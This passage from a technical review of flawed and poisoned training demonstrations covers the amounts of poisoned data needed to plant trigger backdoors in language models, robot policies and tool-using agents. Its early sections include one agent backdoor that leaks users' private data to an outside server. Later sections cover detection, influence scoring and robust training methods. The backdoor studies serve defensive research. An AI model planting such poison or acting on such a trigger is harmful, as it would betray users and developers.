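None of these robot experiments held the number of poisoned demonstrations fixed while varying the amount of clean data, but researchers have done this for language models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports work by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document had ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The attack succeeded if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

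One hundred poisoned documents were not enough to change a model's behavior, but 250 were enough for every size of model. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the text for the smallest standard model and 0.00016% for the largest.

The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning on example answers, which, unlike web text, are demonstrations. They trained an existing chat model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to refuse harmful requests, but added poisoned examples of complying when trigger words were present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference.

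*Malice in Agentland* reports how much poisoned data it takes to change the behavior of agents that use software tools or browse the web. The poisoned examples taught the agent to send a user's private information to an outside server when a trigger appeared. AI models, not people, supplied the demonstrations.

| Clean examples | Poisoned examples | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| About 4,000 (tool use) | 40 | 0% |
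| | 80 | 1% |
| | 100 | 97% |
| About 45,000 (web browsing) | 225 | Just above zero |
| | 454 | 99% |

The web dataset was about 11 times larger, and the attack needed roughly three to five times as many poisoned examples, so the number needed grew more slowly than the dataset. The two settings also differed in their tasks and triggers, so size may not explain the whole difference. The type of trigger mattered. When 5% of the web examples contained a natural-looking text trigger, the attack succeeded 98.2% of the time, compared with 8.4% for a random-looking string of the same length.

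Given the jump from 1% to 97% in the first dataset, if a developer tests a policy trained on 80 poisoned examples and finds almost nothing wrong, they learn very little about what another 20 would do.

### Does the count or the share matter?

For a backdoor, the number of poisoned recordings seems to matter more than their share of the dataset, because clean recordings don't contain the trigger. Suppose 100 poisoned recordings show a blue cup that appears nowhere else. They make up 10% of a dataset of 1,000 recordings and 0.1% of a dataset of 100,000, but in both cases no clean recording shows the right action when the cup is there. The attacker needs only enough repetition for the policy to learn the pattern. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model has to take a certain number of training steps on poisoned examples, though they have not tested this directly.

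The share of poisoned records matters more for the attacker's other aims. An attacker who wants the policy to fail in general must add more poisoned records as the dataset grows, because the error of a policy that averages actions depends on the share of wrong records. If the attacker wants the policy to fail on a chosen input, only the share within that one situation matters, as in the example of the mug and the hidden rim.

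Some backdoors are exceptions too. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on language models trained from human preference ratings, where poisoning less than about 5% of the ratings failed to produce a backdoor that worked on every kind of request.

### Can clean data dilute the poison?

Clarke and colleagues found that adding clean data can make a backdoor stronger. They instructed a language model to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model trained on these lists never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the combined lists answered in German 72.0% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael and never otherwise. Training for just as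 long on the poisoned lists alone had no effect.

They found the same thing with a small network that reads handwritten digits. The poisoned images were 500 digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in the corner and the label 7. The network also trained on correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. In tests, it read 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7. After the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch, that rose to 60.5%. Adding the same number of 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered it to 6.2%.

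In the poisoned examples, the trigger always appears together with the task, so the model can't tell which of them goes with the strange behaviour. Clean examples show the same task without the trigger and without the behaviour, which leaves the trigger as the explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple formula for L, the fraction of the unwanted behaviour that the model shows when the trigger is present:

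L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the values that the researchers chose for illustration, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the formula gives:

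| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Similarity (q) | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | – | 3% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 1 | 76% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 3% |
| 100 | 100,000 | 1 | 6% |

The last row shows why a minimum count is still needed. In the German experiment, the model needed about 500 poisoned lists among 100,000 clean ones. Extreme dilution weakened the effect once training batches contained fewer than one poisoned example on average. The formula is only a rough guide. For instance, it does not account for why one model learned the behaviour from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data.

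These experiments used two small language models and a digit reader, so they do not establish that robot policies behave the same way. But a normal robot dataset would supply the necessary contrast, because most recordings of a task would not contain the trigger. So a developer who trains a policy only on a suspicious batch and finds no harm has not shown that the batch is safe to mix with other data.

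Further training on clean data after the poisoning has had modest results:

- On the industrial arm, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues found that the backdoor still worked in three or four of five trials.
- In one of Huang and colleagues' simulated tests, 5,000 steps of clean training cut the attacker's success from 86.4% to 73.4%. The robot's success at its proper task also fell, from 95.2% to 90.2%.
- In *Malice in Agentland*, the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time after training on thousands of clean examples, although the original poisoning had been very heavy (25% or 50% of the data).
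- Souly and colleagues saw a backdoor that switched the model's language fade slowly during continued training on clean text.

In principle, a developer could do better by adding recordings that show the right action when the trigger is present, because these would directly contradict the poisoned ones. But the developer would need to know what the trigger is.

### Who could get at the data?

One objection to this research is that attackers rarely have the access it assumes. Kalra and colleagues gave their attacker the entire dataset, but companies that record demonstrations with their own staff and robots give outsiders little opportunity to tamper with the data. A backdoor also requires someone to place the trigger in front of the right robot later, and a person who can do that may have simpler ways to cause damage.

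The objection is weaker for open collections such as AXIS, whose recordings came from members of the public, and for datasets that developers merge from many sources. One contributor who supplied 250 recordings to a collection of 50,000 would control 0.5% of it. Nobody has established whether 250 would be enough to change what a robot policy does, but if the count matters more than the share, larger collections offer less protection than they seem to. Souly and colleagues argue that as language models' datasets grow, attackers get more places to insert poison while needing about the same amount.

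Souly and colleagues point out that developers often buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors, and that an attacker could also poison data by joining a contractor's workforce. They add that researchers have studied the feasibility of this much less than the poisoning of web text. In *Malice in Agentland*, hidden instructions poisoned an AI agent's recordings without the attacker having to join a workforce. A person would not normally see or obey such instructions, so collecting demonstrations from people removes this route.

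Checks on incoming recordings would stop some attacks. For example, a recording in which the arm drops a screw should fail AXIS's test of whether it completed the task. Clean-label poisoning would pass, because every recorded action is correct.

There appears to be no publicly known case of someone changing the behaviour of a robot, car or software agent in real use by deliberately poisoning human demonstrations. The 15 attacks on robot control in the survey by Li, Zheng and colleagues are research experiments. Souly and colleagues state that they did not demonstrate a complete attack on a language model either, because they did not test whether their backdoors survive the further training that developers normally do before release. The lack of known cases is only weak reassurance, since an untriggered backdoor may have no visible effect on a policy's performance.

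## Can bad demonstrations be found and traced to their source?

Performance tests can miss a backdoor or a mistake that every operator shares, so developers also check the recordings for corruption. When they find a bad recording, they still have to work out what caused it. If the cause was a miscalibrated robot, for example, deleting the recording won't stop the robot from spoiling later ones until somebody finds and fixes the fault.

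Each source of corruption tends to leave a different pattern in the data.

| Source | Random or repeated? | Depends on the situation? | Stands out from other data? | Evidence that could expose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | Mostly random | A little | Often, as a jolt or a second attempt | A second demonstrator in the same situation |
| Mistaken plan or habit | Repeated by one operator | Yes | Only beside other operators' recordings | A second demonstrator, or the operator's own account |
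| Hard case | Often repeated by many operators | Strongly | Rarely, if the errors agree | A second camera, or the later outcome |
| Recording fault | Usually repeated on the same equipment | Sometimes, as when a late clock matters only during movement | Gaps and jumps do, constant offsets often don't | A second sensor or a calibration log |
| Sensor interference | Repeated wherever the attacker acts | On the place and time | If the sensors disagree | A different type of sensor |
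| Edited or planted recording | Repeated on purpose | On the trigger or the chosen situation | Often not | A file history showing who contributed or changed it |

A developer can often narrow down the cause of errors by grouping them by operator, robot and object position. Suppose the gripper closes two centimetres to the left of the mug in many recordings. If this happens to every operator on only one robot, the robot is probably at fault. If it happens to one operator on every robot, the cause is probably that operator's habit. If it happens to everyone, but only when the mug stands behind a box, the position is probably a hard case. This comparison works only if operators change robots and the dataset records who used which robot.

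### Checks on the file and the physics

The cheapest checks run automatically. For AXIS, the collection of simulated demonstrations recorded in web browsers, Zhao and colleagues use four kinds:

- Structural checks reject files with missing fields or with state and action lists of different lengths.
- Numerical checks reject anomalous values and values that are not finite numbers.
- Physical checks reject recordings in which the robot's state changes too much between rows. At seven rows a second, for example, a hand that jumps 50 cm between rows would be moving at 3.5 metres per second, which is implausible for someone steering a tabletop arm.
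- Task checks test whether the demonstration achieved its goal.

Checking whether a demonstration completed its task is easiest in simulation, where the software can read the position of every object. On a real robot, a person or a vision system has to check the result.

These checks catch only errors that break a rule someone has written. A joint that reads 4° too high throughout a recording still produces smooth, finite values, so the recording can pass all four checks if the operator completed the task.

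### Human review

Inspectors can catch faults that are hard to express as rules, but they need time. For RoboMIND 2.0, Hou and colleagues compile each day's recordings into a report. Inspectors check a random sample first and tell the collection team about any problems immediately, so that operators can adjust. They then review the remaining videos in three stages:

1. They scan each video quickly for major technical faults, such as lost frames or a frozen view.
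2. They watch it frame by frame or in slow motion, looking for the twelve faults on their list.
3. They log the time and nature of each fault, and mark the recording for deletion, correction or repetition.

The dataset contains more than 1,000 hours of recordings. Watching all of it once at half speed would take over 2,000 hours, roughly a year's work for one person.

The logs help with tracing, because a developer can count faults by operator, robot and task. But some faults are hard to see on video. An inspector is unlikely to notice that the images run 87 milliseconds behind the joint readings, or that a joint is close to its limit.

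### Feedback during collection

If operators learn about an error right after an attempt, they can correct a habit before it spoils hundreds of recordings. In *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation*, Narayanan, Shahapurkar and colleagues (2026) tested a system that gives this feedback automatically. A vision-language model estimates task progress from the video every 2.5 seconds. Other software measures jerkiness, time spent near the robot's limits, time spent still, and how often the gripper opens and closes. A language model then tells the operator what went wrong, when, and what to change.

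The researchers first compared the system with an expert on 100 recordings of a humanoid robot putting an object in a box. The expert identified 28 failures. The system flagged 24 of them, missed the other four, and wrongly flagged two successes. It did worst when something partly blocked the view or when progress was hard to judge from the images. In one successful recording of another task, it detected that both arms were close to their joint limits, which was not obvious from the video.

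The system took about 43 seconds to respond after an attempt, or 20 seconds if it began its analysis during the recording. The expert needed only 15 seconds per recording, so automation saves staff time but is slower.

Three novices then made 30 attempts each at passing an object from one robot hand to the other and dropping it in a bin.

| Operator | Feedback | Major errors per attempt | Success rate | Average time |
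|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 2.0 | 66.7% | 45.4 s |
| 2 | No | 2.9 | 53.3% | 71.8 s |
| 3 | Yes | 1.4 | 86.7% | 51.0 s |

Operator 3 may have been better at the task. The measure of success also favours the system, because an attempt counted as successful if the system itself detected no more than three errors. Narayanan and colleagues did not train policies on the recordings, so the study does not show whether feedback produces better training data.

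### Scoring demonstrations by their effect on the policy

All these methods assess how a demonstration looks. Another approach, which takes more computation, estimates how each demonstration affects the trained policy. A developer could measure this effect directly by removing one demonstration, retraining the policy and testing it again, but doing so for thousands of demonstrations would be impractical. Influence functions estimate the effect from a single trained policy.

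Take the earlier steering example, with 100 records. The right action, 0.2, appears in 90 and a full turn, 1, in the other 10, so a policy trained on squared error outputs 0.28. Suppose the developer also has one trusted record with the action 0.2, and the penalty for outputting x when the recorded action is a is ½(x − a)². The calculation has four steps:

1. Find how the penalty on the trusted record changes as the output rises. Its slope at 0.28 is 0.28 − 0.2 = 0.08, so a higher output would make the policy worse.
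2. Find the same slope for each training record. It is 0.28 − 1 = −0.72 for a wrong record and 0.08 for a right one. Training reduces penalties, so wrong records pull the output up and right ones pull it down.
3. Find the curvature of the average training penalty, which determines how far the output moves in response to a pull. Here it is 1.
4. Multiply the two slopes, divide by the curvature and reverse the sign. The influence of a wrong record is −0.08 × (−0.72) = 0.0576, and that of a right record is −0.08 × 0.08 = −0.0064.

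A positive influence means that giving the record more weight would increase the penalty on the trusted record. To estimate the effect of deleting a record, the developer divides its influence by 100, the number of records, and reverses the sign. Deleting a wrong record should change the penalty on the trusted record by −0.000576, and deleting a right one should change it by +0.000064. The actual changes after retraining without the record are −0.000555 and +0.000065, so the estimates are close.

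For a policy with many parameters, the same calculation is

I(z) = −∇L_val(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; θ)

Here z is a training record, θ the policy's parameters, L_val the average penalty on the trusted records, and ℓ the penalty on z. ∇ lists the slopes, one for each parameter, and H is a table of the training penalty's curvatures.

The result depends on the trusted records. If 10% of them also showed a full turn, their average slope at 0.28 would be zero, and every training record would have an influence of zero. The method cannot find an error that the trusted demonstrators make as often as the training demonstrators do.

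In *Quality over Quantity*, Lee, Min and colleagues (2026) adapted this calculation for robots. They left out H, which takes a lot of computation, and scaled every list of slopes to the same length. They then scored each state-action pair by its closest match among the trusted pairs, averaged the scores over each recording, and kept the recordings with the highest averages.

In a simulated test, the training data contained 100 successful and 100 failed attempts to move a can, and the trusted data contained 10 successful attempts. After selection, 99.4% of the remaining state-action pairs came from successful attempts. The policy trained on them succeeded 99.2% of the time, compared with 76.0% for the best competing selection method. On a real robot grasping a banana, the success rates were 86.7% and 56.7%. These figures compare selection methods, so they don't measure the gain over training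 on all the data.

Both tests favoured the method. The bad recordings were outright failures, which a reliable check for task success would also have caught, and the researchers set the number of recordings to keep to the true number of successes. They did not test the method on subtle errors in otherwise successful demonstrations.

A low score also doesn't show that anyone made an error, because the score measures how useful a recording is. In another test, Lee and colleagues used recordings of a robot picking up a peach, a mango, a snack and some gum to train a policy to pick up a banana. None of the recordings was an explicit failure, but half of them had to rank below the rest.

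*CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) replaced the trusted demonstrations with the policy's own attempts. It assigned +1 to each successful attempt and −1 to each failure, then estimated how much each demonstration had made the actions in those attempts more likely. A demonstration's score rises when it encouraged actions that led to success and falls when those actions led to failure. The method needed 25 attempts for each real-robot task and 100 for each simulated one.

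In one task, a robot had to remove a book from a shelf, pulling it horizontally or vertically depending on whether another book lay on top. The two techniques were equally common in the demonstrations, but horizontal pulls appeared more often with a white background. The first policy often pulled horizontally when the background was white, and succeeded only 44% of the time. Horizontal pulls against a white background were scored as harmful, and removing many of them raised the success rate to 84%. The fault lay in the combination of demonstrations rather than in anything the operators did, so an inspector watching them one at a time would probably have missed it.

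Scoring a full dataset in this way costs about as much computing as training the policy.

### Looking for poisoned demonstrations

In 2021, Mostafa Hussein and colleagues proposed a form of behaviour cloning designed to exclude demonstrations that someone corrupted on purpose. It does this by learning a weight for each demonstration together with the policy. This approach suits demonstrations that contradict the others. Clean-label poisoning is harder to detect because every action is correct. Influence scores would probably not reveal it either, unless the trigger appeared in the trusted records or in the policy's test attempts.

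A 2026 defence by Zhang and colleagues edits the robot's camera images while the policy runs and leaves the dataset unchanged. The researchers, who planted backdoors in policies for two industrial arms, use clean demonstrations to identify the parts of the image that matter for the task. If their software finds that the policy's attention falls on a suspicious object outside the task area, it removes the object from the image before the policy chooses an action.

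In five attempts at sorting screws with the trigger present, the robot using the defence completed its proper task five times and carried out the attack once, so either one attempt counted as both or the figures come from separate trials. When the researchers instead trained policies further on clean data, the robot never completed the task with the trigger present. The defence slowed the robot only slightly, from 32 cycles in ten minutes to 29 on a small computer suitable for a factory.

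The defence assumes that the trigger is visible and lies away from the task, so it does not cover a trigger on the screw itself or in a written instruction. It also does not identify the poisoned recordings, but if an irrelevant object keeps attracting the policy's attention, a developer could search the dataset for recordings that contain the object and check who contributed them.

### Do filters remove good demonstrations?

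The main objection to filtering is that it can remove rare correct behaviour, which also looks unusual. Agia and colleagues tested this with a robot that had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. In two thirds of the demonstrations, the robot slid the bin into place, and in the other third it picked the bin up and repositioned it. The researchers then shifted the weight inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable. A policy trained on all the data tried to slide the bin every time and never succeeded.

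DemInf, an earlier filter that favours varied but predictable demonstrations, rated the pick-and-place recordings lower because their movements varied more. A policy trained on its selection still relied on sliding. CUPID linked the failures to the sliding demonstrations and kept more of the others, which raised the success rate to between 84% and 88%. This was possible only because the test attempts used the altered bin, since sliding might have scored well with an ordinary one.

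Human inspectors and simple rules can both treat useful behavior as a fault. Hou and colleagues' list of faults includes a second grasp, although recoveries can help a policy with difficult movements. Zhao and colleagues delete moments when no joint moves by more than a small threshold, which could remove useful pauses as well as hesitation.

When Lee and colleagues selected individual state-action pairs, they ended up with too many grasping moments and too few reaching movements and alternative strategies. Keeping or discarding whole recordings gave better results, but developers then can't keep the good part of a flawed recording.

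Whether filtering helps also depends on the task. Agia and colleagues tested three robomimic tasks:

- On Transport, a two-armed task, a policy trained on less than a third of the 300 demonstrations did better than a published policy of the same type that was more than ten times larger.
- On Lift, about 15% of the demonstrations were enough for the best performance.
- On Square, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse.

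On Square, however, a newer method, *TUCO* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), removed half of the training demonstrations and produced a better policy than the full set did. CUPID scores each demonstration separately, so it can keep several that help in the same way. Suppose demonstrations A and B each support successful attempts 1 and 2, while C supports successful attempts 3 and 4. If all three have the same total score, CUPID ranks the pair A and B equal to the pair A and C. TUCO also takes into account which attempts each demonstration affects, so it ranks A and C higher. On Square, it beat CUPID by 14.2 percentage points when both removed half of the data. Some of the harm from filtering therefore seems to come from ignoring how demonstrations complement one another.

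Zhu and colleagues also used TUCO to choose simulated demonstrations to combine with 10 real ones. Across three real-robot tasks, policies succeeded 25.8% of the time with all 1,200 simulated demonstrations and 85.8% with the 600 that TUCO selected. A random 600 also gave 25.8%, so the improvement did not come just from using less data. This is good evidence that selection matters. Because TUCO was selecting simulated demonstrations that would transfer to a real robot, the result is only weak evidence about finding human error.

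### Can behaviour reveal whether an action was an error?

If a recording shows the gripper opening eight centimetres above the box, a second sensor can establish whether it really opened there, but not whether the operator meant to open it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot settle questions of intent.

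They describe a person using two unknowns. The reward function, R, expresses what the person wants by assigning a value to each action in each state. The planner, p, turns those wants into behaviour, and includes all the person's skills, biases and lapses. The result is the person's policy, π:

p(R) = π

An observer sees π and has to work out p and R. But for any behaviour and any goal, there is a planner that connects them. The proof is short: choose a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the goal is. All these explanations therefore fit the early release equally well:

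| What the operator wants | How the operator chooses actions |
|---|---|
| The mug safely in the box | Competently, except for opening the gripper too early here |
| The mug dropped from a height | Competently |
| Nothing in particular | By a fixed rule that gives the observed action in each state |
| To do exactly what the recordings show | By choosing the most rewarding action at each moment |
| To avoid doing what the recordings show | By choosing the least rewarding action at each moment |

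Occam's razor, the principle of choosing the simplest explanation, tends to favour the last three explanations, even though they are absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward. Any explanation that fits has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of the behaviour itself. The three absurd explanations are almost that short, because each consists of the behaviour plus a few instructions. A realistic explanation also has to specify which actions were errors and how strong each bias was, which probably makes it longer.

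Choosing the simplest explanation is not even enough to determine whether the operator wanted to protect the mug or break it, because reversing both the goal and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the length of the program.

The argument assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every state, so collecting more recordings would not help. It also assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the right explanation has the shortest code. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that realistic explanations are longer. They do not prove this, but they support it with evidence that human biases are complicated and that people disagree about what is rational.

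Armstrong and Mindermann answer several objections. One is that a measure of simplicity should also count running time, because some of the absurd explanations are slow to compute. They show that the fixed rule remains nearly as simple under such a measure, and that the other two do as well if the planner can read the program that defines the goal. Another objection is that the planner and the goal should be required to be about equally complex. This would exclude the three absurd explanations, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that other explanations could meet the requirement and be just as useless.

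Looking at how a person reasons might help show what they want. Suppose Alice is playing poker against Bob and decides to call. She may want to win his money or to flatter him by letting him win. If she estimates her chances of winning from the cards and calls because her chances are good, she wants the money. If she estimates her chances from Bob's confident behaviour and calls because her chances are poor, she wants him to win. But an observer could tell these motives apart only by knowing what each step in her reasoning means, which is hard to establish for a human brain.

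The most natural objection is that people judge each other's errors and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but conclude that people must share assumptions about goals and rationality that they did not learn from observing behaviour alone. They hope a few such assumptions would make it possible to infer the rest from data. Many methods already assume that people usually choose better actions and err at random, though these methods can go wrong when somebody repeats the same error.

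In a robotics laboratory, the task instruction supplies one of the missing assumptions. If a supervisor asked the operator to put the mug in the box, the developer can reasonably treat dropping it outside as an error, so the problem is much less severe for task failures than the theorem might suggest. But the instruction may not specify how fast to move, which route to take or where to grip the mug, so the developer cannot tell from it whether a detour was a mistake or a precaution. The developer can ask the operator, although Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of the questions can change people's judgements about their own values.

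Ordinary driving recordings often lack even an instruction, so a driver's position off the centre of the lane could reflect carelessness, preference or caution.

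## Can a training method tolerate corruption it cannot find?

A developer who cannot tell which records are wrong can still choose a training method that limits their effect. Most such methods assume only that correct records outnumber wrong ones.

### Means, medians and batches

Suppose five records of the same state contain the actions 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3. The mean and the median are both 0.2. If a fault changes the last value to 100, the mean rises to 20.14 and the median stays at 0.2. A single extreme value can move a mean by any amount, but a median stays within the range of the genuine values unless about half of them are altered.

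Behaviour cloning minimises the mean penalty, so a few extreme records can dominate it. Minimising the median penalty would ignore too much, because the median can stay low even when the policy is completely wrong on almost half of the pairs. The median of means is a compromise between the two. It divides the data at random into batches, calculates the mean of each batch, and takes the median of those means. A bad value affects only its own batch's mean, so as long as fewer than half of the batches contain one, the median stays within the range of the clean batches' means. Larger batches give more accurate means but are more likely to contain a bad value.

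### Robust behaviour cloning

Liu and colleagues apply this idea to the training penalty. Their method, robust behaviour cloning, trains two policies at once, π and a competitor π′, by repeating four steps:

1. Divide the pairs at random into batches of at most 1/(3ε) pairs, where ε is the corruption fraction.
2. For each batch, subtract the average penalty of π′ from the average penalty of π.
3. Find the batch where this gap has its median value.
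4. Update both policies using that batch.

The aim is to find

π̂ = arg min over π of max over π′ of median over j of [ℓ_j(π) − ℓ_j(π′)]

where ℓ_j(π) is the average penalty of π on batch j. If no competitor can beat π on the median batch, π should be close to the expert. The update in step 4 lowers the penalty of π to shrink the gap and lowers the penalty of π′ to widen it. Both policies therefore take an ordinary cloning step, and the robustness comes entirely from the choice of batch.

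A small example shows why this choice tends to exclude bad records. Suppose the right action is 0.2, π outputs 0.25, π′ outputs 0.2, and the penalty is the squared distance.

| Recorded action | Penalty for π | Penalty for π′ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (right) | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.0025 |
| 1 (wrong) | 0.5625 | 0.64 | −0.0775 |
| −1 (wrong) | 1.5625 | 1.44 | 0.1225 |

Actions far from the right one produce large gaps, positive or negative, so batches that contain them usually lie far from the median.

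With 60,000 pairs and an ε of 0.1, the limit is 3.33 pairs per batch, so the method uses 20,000 batches of three. The 6,000 bad pairs can spoil at most 6,000 batches, or 30%, which leaves at least 14,000 clean ones. The bad batches can still shift the median. If they all had the largest gaps, the median batch would be about 71% of the way up the ranking of clean batches instead of halfway. More data with the same share of bad pairs would not reduce this shift.

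The developer has to know ε, or at least an upper limit for it, to choose the batch size. At an ε of 0.2, the highest rate in the experiments, the rule allows only one pair per batch, so the method takes a median of individual gaps without averaging. Above one third, no batch size satisfies the rule, although the formal definition of corruption allows any ε below one half.

### What the guarantee promises

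The main theorem states that, with high probability,

average over the expert's states of ‖π̂ − π_E‖² = O(log(|Π|/δ)/N + τ)

For a single state, ‖π̂ − π_E‖ measures how much the action probabilities of the trained policy and the expert differ. It ranges from 0 if the probabilities are identical to 1 if the policy and the expert have no action in common. N is the number of pairs, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, and δ controls the chance that the bound fails. τ is the final value of the objective, and O means that a constant factor is omitted.

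The first term halves when the amount of data doubles, as it does for ordinary cloning on clean data. The second term, τ, includes a part of order ε and a part from imperfect optimisation, and more data does not remove either. The abstract's claim of "nearly the same error scaling" as cloning on expert data therefore applies only to the first term.

No method could eliminate the part of order ε. Suppose ε is 0.1 and one state makes up 20% of the data. An adversary can alter half of that state's records so that actions A and B appear equally often. The data could then have come from an expert who always does A or one who always does B. A learner that gives each action probability ½ is at distance ½ from both experts in that state, so its squared distance is ¼ there and 0.05 on average over all states. Any other choice would be farther from one of the two experts, and a larger dataset would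 not help.

Because the guarantee averages over the expert's states, it also offers little protection in rare ones. A policy that is completely wrong in a state where the expert spends 1% of the time adds only 0.01 to the average. The objective has the same weakness. If two policies act identically except in one situation, their gap is zero on every batch without a pair from that situation. If more than half of the batches lack such a pair, the median gap is zero, and the objective does not favor the correct policy. With batches of three, this applies to any situation that makes up less than a sixth of the data. A real network can still learn rare situations, because the method reshuffles the batches at every step and some of the selected ones will contain those pairs.

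A second theorem turns the first into a limit on lost reward:

lost reward = O( 1/(1 − γ)² × √(log(|Π|/δ)/N + τ) )

The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. If γ is 0.99 and each step earns at most one point, the total reward cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), or 100 points. Suppose the hidden constant is 1 and the sum under the root is 0.1. The theorem then allows a loss of about 3,160 points, far more than the policy could lose. The sum would have to fall below 0.0001 for the theorem to limit the loss to less than 100 points.

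One step of the published proof also appears to be wrong. It replaces the average of a quantity's nth power with the nth power of its average, and these are generally not equal. For example, if a quantity is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1, the average of its square is 0.625, but the square of its average is 0.5625. The difference goes in the direction that breaks the argument, and n in the proof is the number of batches, which is 20,000 in the example above. A different proof might still establish the result. The theorems also assume a finite list of candidate policies that includes the expert's, and an exact solution to a problem that the algorithm solves only approximately. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the guarantee is.

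### How the method performed

Liu and colleagues tested robust behaviour cloning on four simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker, a running "half-cheetah" and a four-legged ant. With 60,000 state-action pairs and up to 20% corruption, the robust method earned nearly as much reward as the expert, while plain cloning failed. They then fixed corruption at 15% and varied the dataset from 5,000 to 80,000 pairs. At every size, the robust method nearly matched plain cloning trained on clean data. Plain cloning trained on corrupted data did not reach the expert's level even with 80,000 pairs.

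The robust method took 134 to 597 seconds to reach 95% of the expert's reward, depending on the robot, while ordinary cloning on clean data took 49 to 174 seconds. The robust method was 2.4 to 4.2 times slower, although the paper calls the times comparable.

The tests also used software experts and artificial errors, which were easier to handle than human mistakes. The researchers overwrote actions after the recording, so a wrong action never took the robot into an unfamiliar state, as a real slip can. They chose the rows to corrupt at random, which spread the errors evenly across all situations, so wrong actions were never the majority in any situation.

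### Earlier ways to discount bad records

In *Behavioral Cloning from Noisy Demonstrations*, Sasaki and Yamashina (2021) train a policy by ordinary cloning and then retrain it several times. In each round, they weight every state-action pair by the probability that the previous policy gave to the recorded action.

Suppose 60% of the records of one state show the right action and the other 40% all show the same wrong action. Ordinary cloning gives the two actions probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. In the second round, the weighted shares are 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so the right action's probability rises to 0.36/0.52, or 69%. By the fifth round, it is 88%. But if the wrong action starts with 60%, the same arithmetic raises it to 88%.

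On four simulated robots, policies trained this way scored 0.75 on average, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is the expert. A single policy trained by plain cloning scored 0.20. Some of the improvement came from combining five policies, which raised plain cloning's score to 0.44. The method did worse when the demonstrator's errors were always the same action than when they varied. It takes about 25 times as much computation as plain cloning. Sasaki and Yamashina left for future work errors that depend on the situation, which they considered more common in reality.

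In tests by Liu and colleagues, reweighting did worse than robust behaviour cloning. They argue that if an outlier gets a large weight in one round, its influence grows further in the next, while a correct but unusual record can lose weight.

Tangkaratt, Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama (2021), in *Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations*, take a different approach. They train a classifier to distinguish demonstrations from the policy's own attempts, while the policy learns by trial and error to produce behaviour that the classifier accepts as a demonstration. The robustness comes from a symmetric loss, a penalty ℓ for which ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) always equals the same constant c, where z is the classifier's score. If a fraction ρ of the examples have the wrong label, the average penalty for a given score is

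(1 − ρ)ℓ(z) + ρℓ(−z) = (1 − 2ρ)ℓ(z) + ρc

If ρ is below one half, wrong labels only rescale the penalty and add a constant, so the best classifier stays the same. The researchers extend this argument to demonstrations from a mix of experts and non-experts, provided most come from experts.

In simulation, Tangkaratt and colleagues mixed an expert's records with records from less well-trained versions of the same software agent. Their method did better than earlier ones once the non-expert share reached roughly 20%, and it still worked at about 43%. However, each policy practised for 20 million steps, which would take a real robot more than three weeks of continuous operation at ten steps a second.

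Offline reinforcement learning avoids this practice by learning from fixed recordings, but each record must also include a reward. In 2021, Xuezhou Zhang and three colleagues studied offline reinforcement learning when an adversary can replace a fraction ε of the records. According to Liu and colleagues, the effect of ε in that work scales with the dimension of the problem. Recorded rewards can help identify bad actions, but ordinary demonstrations do not include rewards.

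Developers can also try to repair suspect demonstrations before training. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Imitation Learning from Purified Demonstrations*, train a diffusion model on a small set of demonstrations known to be good. They add random noise to each suspect state-action pair and use the model to remove the noise, which should remove the original error too. Too little noise leaves the error in place, while too much makes the model replace the pair with one resembling the trusted set, losing whatever the suspect demonstration could have added. The approach assumes that bad demonstrations are mostly good ones with small disturbances, which fits errors caused by an unsteady hand better than errors caused by a wrong plan.

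### Inferring what the teacher meant

In *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, Sagheb and Losey (2025) assume that a person's recorded action is often close to the one they intended. Their method, Counter-BC, lets the policy choose any action within a distance Δ of the recorded one.

Suppose the right action is 0.2 in three similar states, but an unsteady operator recorded 0.1, 0.35 and 0.2. A flexible network trained by plain cloning can learn all three values, including the errors. If Δ is 0.2, the permitted ranges are −0.1 to 0.3, 0.15 to 0.55, and 0 to 0.4, so a policy that always outputs 0.2 stays within all of them.

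For each recorded pair (s, a), the penalty is

−Σ π̃(a′ | s) log π(a′ | s)

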